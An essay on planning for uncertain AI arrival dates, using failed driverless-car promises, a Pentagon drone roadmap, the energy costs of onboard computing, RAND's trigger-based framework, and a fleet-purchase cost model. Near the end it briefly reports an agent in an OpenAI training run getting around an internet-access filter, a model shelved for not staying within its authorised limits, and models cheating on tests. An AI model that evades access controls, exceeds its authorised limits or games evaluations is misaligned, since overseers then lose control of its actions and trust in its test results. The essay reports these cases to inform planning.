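These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, but researchers need computing power to test new ideas. Epoch AI says that AI companies divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users, so a shortage would force them to cut at least one. Cutting experiments could slow the algorithmic progress that was supposed to make up for the missing power. AI that helps with research could speed up that progress if it finds better algorithms with fewer experiments.

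Waits for grid connections can do little to delay human-level AI if it is otherwise on track for 2027 or 2028, because companies would train it mostly at sites that already have power or are well under construction. A shortage of memory chips or a loss of investor confidence could delay it more. A lack of electricity is more likely to delay AI expected in the 2030s. But even a five-year delay would be much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters, some of whom expect human-level AI before 2030 and others after 2050.

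## Planning autonomous machines and software agents under uncertain dates

People who buy vehicles, design robots or hand work to software agents have to decide before forecasters agree on dates. Planning around a single date is the simplest approach, but it is unreliable. Companies announced dates for driverless cars for years, and most of those dates passed without the promised cars.

### Driverless cars, promised and delivered

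In 2012, when Google had about a dozen computer-controlled cars, its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that such cars would be commercially available within a decade (MPR News, *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012). Nissan (2013) promised "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive" in several models by 2020. Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car by 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals, to be used first for ride-hailing (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). It planned to do this partly by buying or investing in start-ups (Korosec, *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*, 2016).

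Some promises were bolder. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, suggested in 2015 that people could buy a driverless car in about four years, and hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a licence (Fortune (2015)). In February 2019 Elon Musk said he was certain that a Tesla would be able to drive itself to its owner's destination that year (Fortune (2019)). Two months later he said he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*.

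| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brin: driverless cars commercially available | 2022 | Partly met. Waymo sold driverless rides in Phoenix from 2020, but nobody sold the cars |
| Nissan: Autonomous Drive in several models | 2020 | Nissan sold systems that help a driver, who still has to pay attention |
| Urmson: a driverless car to buy | 2019 | Missed |
| Ford: ride-hailing cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed. Argo AI, which was developing the software, closed in 2022 |
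| Musk: a Tesla that drives itself | 2019 | Missed. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in November 2026 |

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities by Compton's count (*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a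 week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

This is a real business, but still a tiny part of transport. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's fleet estimates by city, and they add up to at least 3,600 cars. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 200 million are about one mile in 16,000.

### Why the dates were wrong

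The early evidence that autonomous cars could drive safely was much weaker than it sounded. By 2012 Google's cars had driven more than 300,000 miles without an accident. When an event hasn't happened in n trials, the usual rule gives 95% confidence only that its rate is below 3 ÷ n, which here is 10 crashes per million miles. According to El Español, human drivers in the areas Waymo serves have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so Google's record was compatible with a car well over twice as dangerous as a human driver. The cars also had people on board who could take over.

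Showing that self-driving cars have fewer deaths than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they have fewer injuries, because deaths are rarer. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive some 250 million miles without one to show that they do better. Waymo's total passed that distance only in 2026. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers on the same streets. By that measure, they are well above human level in the cities where they operate, though the result doesn't carry over to roads they haven't driven.

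Capability held Tesla's robotaxis back more than the law did. Musk warned in 2019 that regulators might delay Tesla, but he also said he was confident of approval "somewhere", and Texas had allowed cars without a human driver since 2017. Tesla still put safety monitors in the cars when it started its service there in 2025. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

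Approval mattered more in California. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but California did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Regulators can also withdraw approval. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the service in 2024.

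A company with a working, approved car still has to build a fleet, open depots and find customers city by city. In September 2026 Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California, its best month there, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Empty miles use energy and wear out the car without bringing in fares, so a car that drives better than people can still be expensive to run.

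Tesla's progress is harder to measure. The company claims 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a car registered in Texas is not necessarily carrying riders. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription. If the first deliveries arrive in December as planned, people will be able to own something like the car Urmson described, about seven years after the date he gave.

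Brin's forecast was the vaguest and came closest. According to Fortune, most car executives in 2015 thought a commercial driverless car was at least a decade away. That estimate also looks better now than Urmson's answer. A buyer who believed the bold dates would have been a few years too early for a limited taxi service and far too early for anything on the scale Musk described.

### A military roadmap

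Armed forces plan over longer periods than carmakers, but their dates have been no more accurate. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032* (2007) covers plans for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels over 25 years. It repeats two goals Congress set in 2000. A third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of the ground combat vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems programme by 2015.

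Neither goal was met. American long-range bombers still carried crews in 2010, and the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, six years before the second deadline. The goals didn't require human-level AI, because Congress had asked for remotely controlled machines, and the United States was already flying armed Predator drones by remote control in 2001. They depended on budgets and on what commanders wanted to buy.

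Counting all American military aircraft makes the first goal look almost met. Nearly a third were unmanned by 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, but most of those were small Ravens, which soldiers launch by hand. Drones spread quickly where they were cheap and useful, mainly for ground surveillance. They were hardly adopted in the role Congress had chosen, so anyone who had planned bases or pilot training around the roadmap's dates would have prepared for the wrong aircraft.

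### Why energy matters more on the move

A vehicle or robot has to carry its energy, so each extra watt shortens its trips or makes its battery heavier, whereas a data centre can buy more electricity at a small cost compared with that of its chips. A vehicle or robot also usually works alone, so it can't use the batching that makes language models efficient in data centres.

Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, calculated what would happen if driverless cars became common:

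yearly emissions = number of cars × computer power × hours driven a year × emissions per kilowatt-hour

If a billion cars were each driven for an hour a day with a computer that draws 0.84 kilowatts, powering the computers would emit as much carbon dioxide as all the world's data centres did in 2018. The computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year, almost two-thirds of what data centres used in 2025. If each computer drew 2.5 kilowatts, 335 million cars would reach the 2018 emissions level.

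They also simulated 95% of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles driving themselves, and concluded that each vehicle's computer must draw less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep emissions below the 2018 data-centre level in 90% of cases. That limit is too high. With their average inputs of 0.79 hours of driving a day and 471 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, emissions reach the data-centre level at 0.9 kilowatts. The 1.2-kilowatt figure seems to be the power at which emissions exceed that level in 90% of cases. Keeping emissions below it in 90% of cases would require a limit of about 0.7 kilowatts.

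The study doesn't calculate range, but that is simple to do:

range = battery energy ÷ (driving energy per kilometre + computer power ÷ speed)

Take an invented electric car with a 75-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre apart from its computer, for a range of 500 kilometres. For simplicity, the driving energy is the same at both speeds:

| Computer power | Range at 30 km/h | Range at 100 km/h |
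|---|---|---|
| None | 500 km | 500 km |
| 0.84 kW | 421 km | 473 km |
| 2.5 kW | 321 km | 429 km |
| 10 kW, one brain-equivalent on Sharma's assumptions | 155 km | 300 km |

The computer uses energy by the hour, so it reduces range most in slow traffic, where a robotaxi spends much of its time. A car that loses a sixth of its range is still useful, but one that loses two-thirds would have to charge several times a day.

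Robots have less energy to spare. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, draws between 40 and 130 watts. Suppose a robot has a 2-kilowatt-hour battery and its motors and sensors draw an average of 400 watts. Without a computer, it would run for 5 hours. With Thor at 130 watts, it would run about 3 hours 45 minutes, and with a 1-kilowatt computer, less than an hour and a half.

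Thor can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, at least for very imprecise arithmetic. But it has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read at most 273 gigabytes a second, so a network that filled the memory could use all its parameters only about twice a second. If it used each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per reading, the chip would run at about a thousandth of its peak speed. It can run faster when it uses each parameter it reads on many inputs, such as the parts of a camera image. Neuromorphic chips might also help if someone finds a way to make them as capable.

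Designers can leave a robot's slower decisions, such as route planning, to a data centre, but the robot's onboard computer has to handle the urgent ones. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly 3 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and it has to keep braking and steering when the connection fails.

Sudhakar and colleagues compared ten existing and announced products for onboard computing and found that operations per joule doubled about every 2.8 years, though the products vary a lot around that trend. Cars last 10 to 20 years. If that trend continued, the computer in a 15-year-old car would be about 40 times less efficient than one in a new car, unless the owner could replace it.

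### RAND's alternative to picking a date

A planner can look for decisions that remain sound whichever date is right, instead of choosing a date. A RAND report by Sarma and colleagues sets out a way to do this. Language models wrote most of the report under human direction, and people checked it. The checking was important because reviewers found references to papers that didn't exist. The report contains no new data, so the value of its advice depends on its reasoning.

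Forecasts often treat three separate events as one. A capability exists once some system can perform the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use the system in products and ordinary work, and social change begins when it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of little effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be correct.

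The gaps between these events vary. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Robots are likely to spread more like electrical machinery, because someone has to build and pay for each one. Software agents can spread as fast as ChatGPT, though companies may still take years to reorganise work around them.

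The report then weighs acting too early against acting too late. The case for acting early is that a dangerous AI without safeguards could do enormous harm, while spending on testing and expertise a decade too soon wastes relatively little. A simple rule expresses this:

prepare if chance of needing it × loss avoided > cost of preparing

If preparation costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20, it is worth doing whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 5%. But someone can always imagine a bigger loss, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this argument, taken to extremes, could justify almost any spending on precautions. Precautions also have drawbacks that are hard to see. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempt because of them.

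Their answer is to sort actions by how much they depend on a date. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and ways to track progress are useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if it comes soon, and waiting to help workers makes sense only if it comes late. For most decisions, the report looks to an observed event rather than a forecast:

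| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a developer's system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even before release |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, since stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Support for displaced workers | When wages and jobs change, using systems set up years earlier |

Legislatures need years to set up retraining or better unemployment insurance, so a government that starts only when jobs disappear will be late. To have these programs ready in time, a government has to pay to set them up in advance, even if it never uses them.

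The report suggests abandoning long timelines if, among other triggers, an AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or more than half of AI research is substantially automated. When the first trigger would be met depends heavily on its wording. METR's newest results put GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a work-week, so a two-week horizon is one doubling away, or 3.6 months at the recent rate. If the trigger required 80% success, it would be met about 11 months later, assuming the 80% horizon is still one-eighth as long as the 50% horizon.

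Sarma and colleagues warn against responding automatically when such an indicator is reached. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that people expected to stay too hard for it for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They see the indicators as a way to organise regular reassessment. That is sensible for a government with many aims, but it also makes it possible to explain away every warning. A planner can reduce that risk by committing to a review, with a named person responsible and a deadline, whenever a trigger is met.

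### A fleet that lasts 15 years

An invented example shows how a buyer can use probabilities without choosing a date. A company needs a fleet of vehicles for 15 years. A fixed design costs 100, and an upgradeable one, with room for a better computer, sensors and power supply, costs 115. If better AI makes a refit worthwhile later, it costs 60 for the fixed fleet and 15 for the upgradeable one. With p as the chance of needing the refit, the expected costs are:

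- Fixed: 100 + 60p
- Upgradeable: 115 + 15p

They are equal when 45p = 15, so the upgradeable fleet is cheaper on average if p is more than one third.

| Chance of needing a refit | Fixed | Upgradeable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 106 | 116.5 |
| One third | 120 | 120 |
| 50% | 130 | 122.5 |
| 80% | 148 | 127 |

The buyer would make the same decision whether the chance is 50% or 80%, so more research on the forecast is worth paying for only if it could move the estimate across the threshold where the decision changes.

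In some published forecasts, advanced AI arrives within the working life of a fleet that runs from 2027 to 2042, and in others it arrives later. AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but gave full automation of labour less than a 20% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a one-in-four chance by then, after accounting for the possibility that it never arrives this century.

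But the buyer cares about a different event from any of those. The fleet may only need to handle snow or roadworks, while HLMI has to be able to perform surgery. The capability the fleet needs could easily come much sooner than the survey dates. Waymo's cars already have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although HLMI doesn't exist yet.

A new capability may not lead to a refit, because regulators might reject it or it might run on the old computer after a software update. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the capability arrives in time, a 70% chance of approval if it does, and a 60% chance that it then needs new hardware. The chance of a refit is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, barely over the threshold. The buyer would learn more from asking regulators and engineers about the last two probabilities than from another AGI survey.

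The decision also depends on when the refit would happen. A refit in the fourteenth year would hardly be worth doing, so only capabilities that arrive earlier should count. Later savings are also worth less today. If the refit comes after eight years and the company discounts future costs at 5% a year, the saving of 45 is worth about 30 now, and the threshold rises from 33% to 49%.

A company that can't tolerate a large loss might choose the upgradeable fleet even below the threshold, because it would waste only 15 if it never refitted the vehicles, but would pay 30 more than it had to if it bought fixed ones and needed the refit. It could also lease the vehicles or order half now and half in five years, although either option would give up some of the savings from a single large order.

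### Letting tests decide what agents may do

Companies don't need a 15-year plan for a software agent, because they can replace it within days. Deciding how much to let each version do is harder, and leading AI developers base part of that decision on tests. Sarma and colleagues describe safety frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that call for stronger protections when a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, regardless of the year.

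OpenAI applied this to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", its highest cybersecurity risk level, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run of one kind until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

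OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers who had scheduled products around that release would have had to change their plans at short notice.

Some pauses did not follow a planned test. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It set no date for resuming, saying only that it would do so once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic said in *Improving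 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These delays were short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, two weeks without progress would set it back by about an eighth of a doubling. An open-ended pause could set a company back much further, particularly if its competitors carried on.

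A business that uses agents can set its own thresholds for when to stop checking their work. Suppose an agent prepares payments, each check by a person costs $3, and each uncaught error costs $200. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. By the rule used above for car crashes, 200 payments in a row without an error would give 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If an error cost $30,000, the agent would need 30,000 error-free payments in a row, so it makes more sense to keep a person in charge of large payments.

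The business has to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, because results for the old version may not apply to the new one. It should also keep staff or software that can take over if the provider withdraws the model or a new version fails.

### When triggers fail

A trigger is useful only if it fires early enough to allow time for a response. For a capability that doubles at a steady rate, the planner can work out where to set it:

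trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed to respond ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that a government needs safeguards in place before AI's time horizon reaches one work-year, about 2,000 hours, and that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Time needed to respond | Horizon at which to start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | About 700 hours |
| 18 months | About 88 hours |
| 3 years | About 4 hours |

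RAND's example of a project that takes several weeks would therefore give about 18 months' warning. If the doubling time is 89 days, the trigger for 18 months' warning falls to a task of about 28 hours, which Astra has already passed. Anything that takes three years, such as some new power stations, had to start in late 2025. Slow preparations have to begin based on a forecast, because waiting for a test to show they are needed would leave too little time.

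Tests can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the supporting software, so a trigger set at 90% would have fired with one version of that software but not the other. Models sometimes cheat, and developers may train them, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the test. Sarma and colleagues say that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. In a table of indicators written early in 2026, they described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September Astra had solved nearly all of that benchmark's hardest tier.

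One recommendation is to use several indicators rather than one, and to have organisations independent of the developers run tests with fresh or secret questions. These measures make cheating harder, but somebody still has to judge what to do when the indicators disagree.

A company can also change its triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The developer that finds a dangerous capability usually has the most to lose by stopping. Outside evaluators can make such a finding harder to ignore, but only a law or contract can force a company to act on it.

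Even when the triggers work, the upgradeable fleet in the example costs 15 more from the start, and the buyer may have paid for the wrong kind of flexibility. New sensors might not fit the space left for them, or a better computer might need more cooling. If there is a 30% chance that the upgradeable fleet will need the full refit at 60, its expected refit cost rises from 15 to 28.5, and the threshold rises from 33% to 48%.

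Tesla ran into a version of this problem when it told customers in 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, because nobody knew how much computing the cars would need. It was later able to replace the computers in many of those cars. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that the next generation of computers would also need replacing for customers who had paid for the self-driving software.
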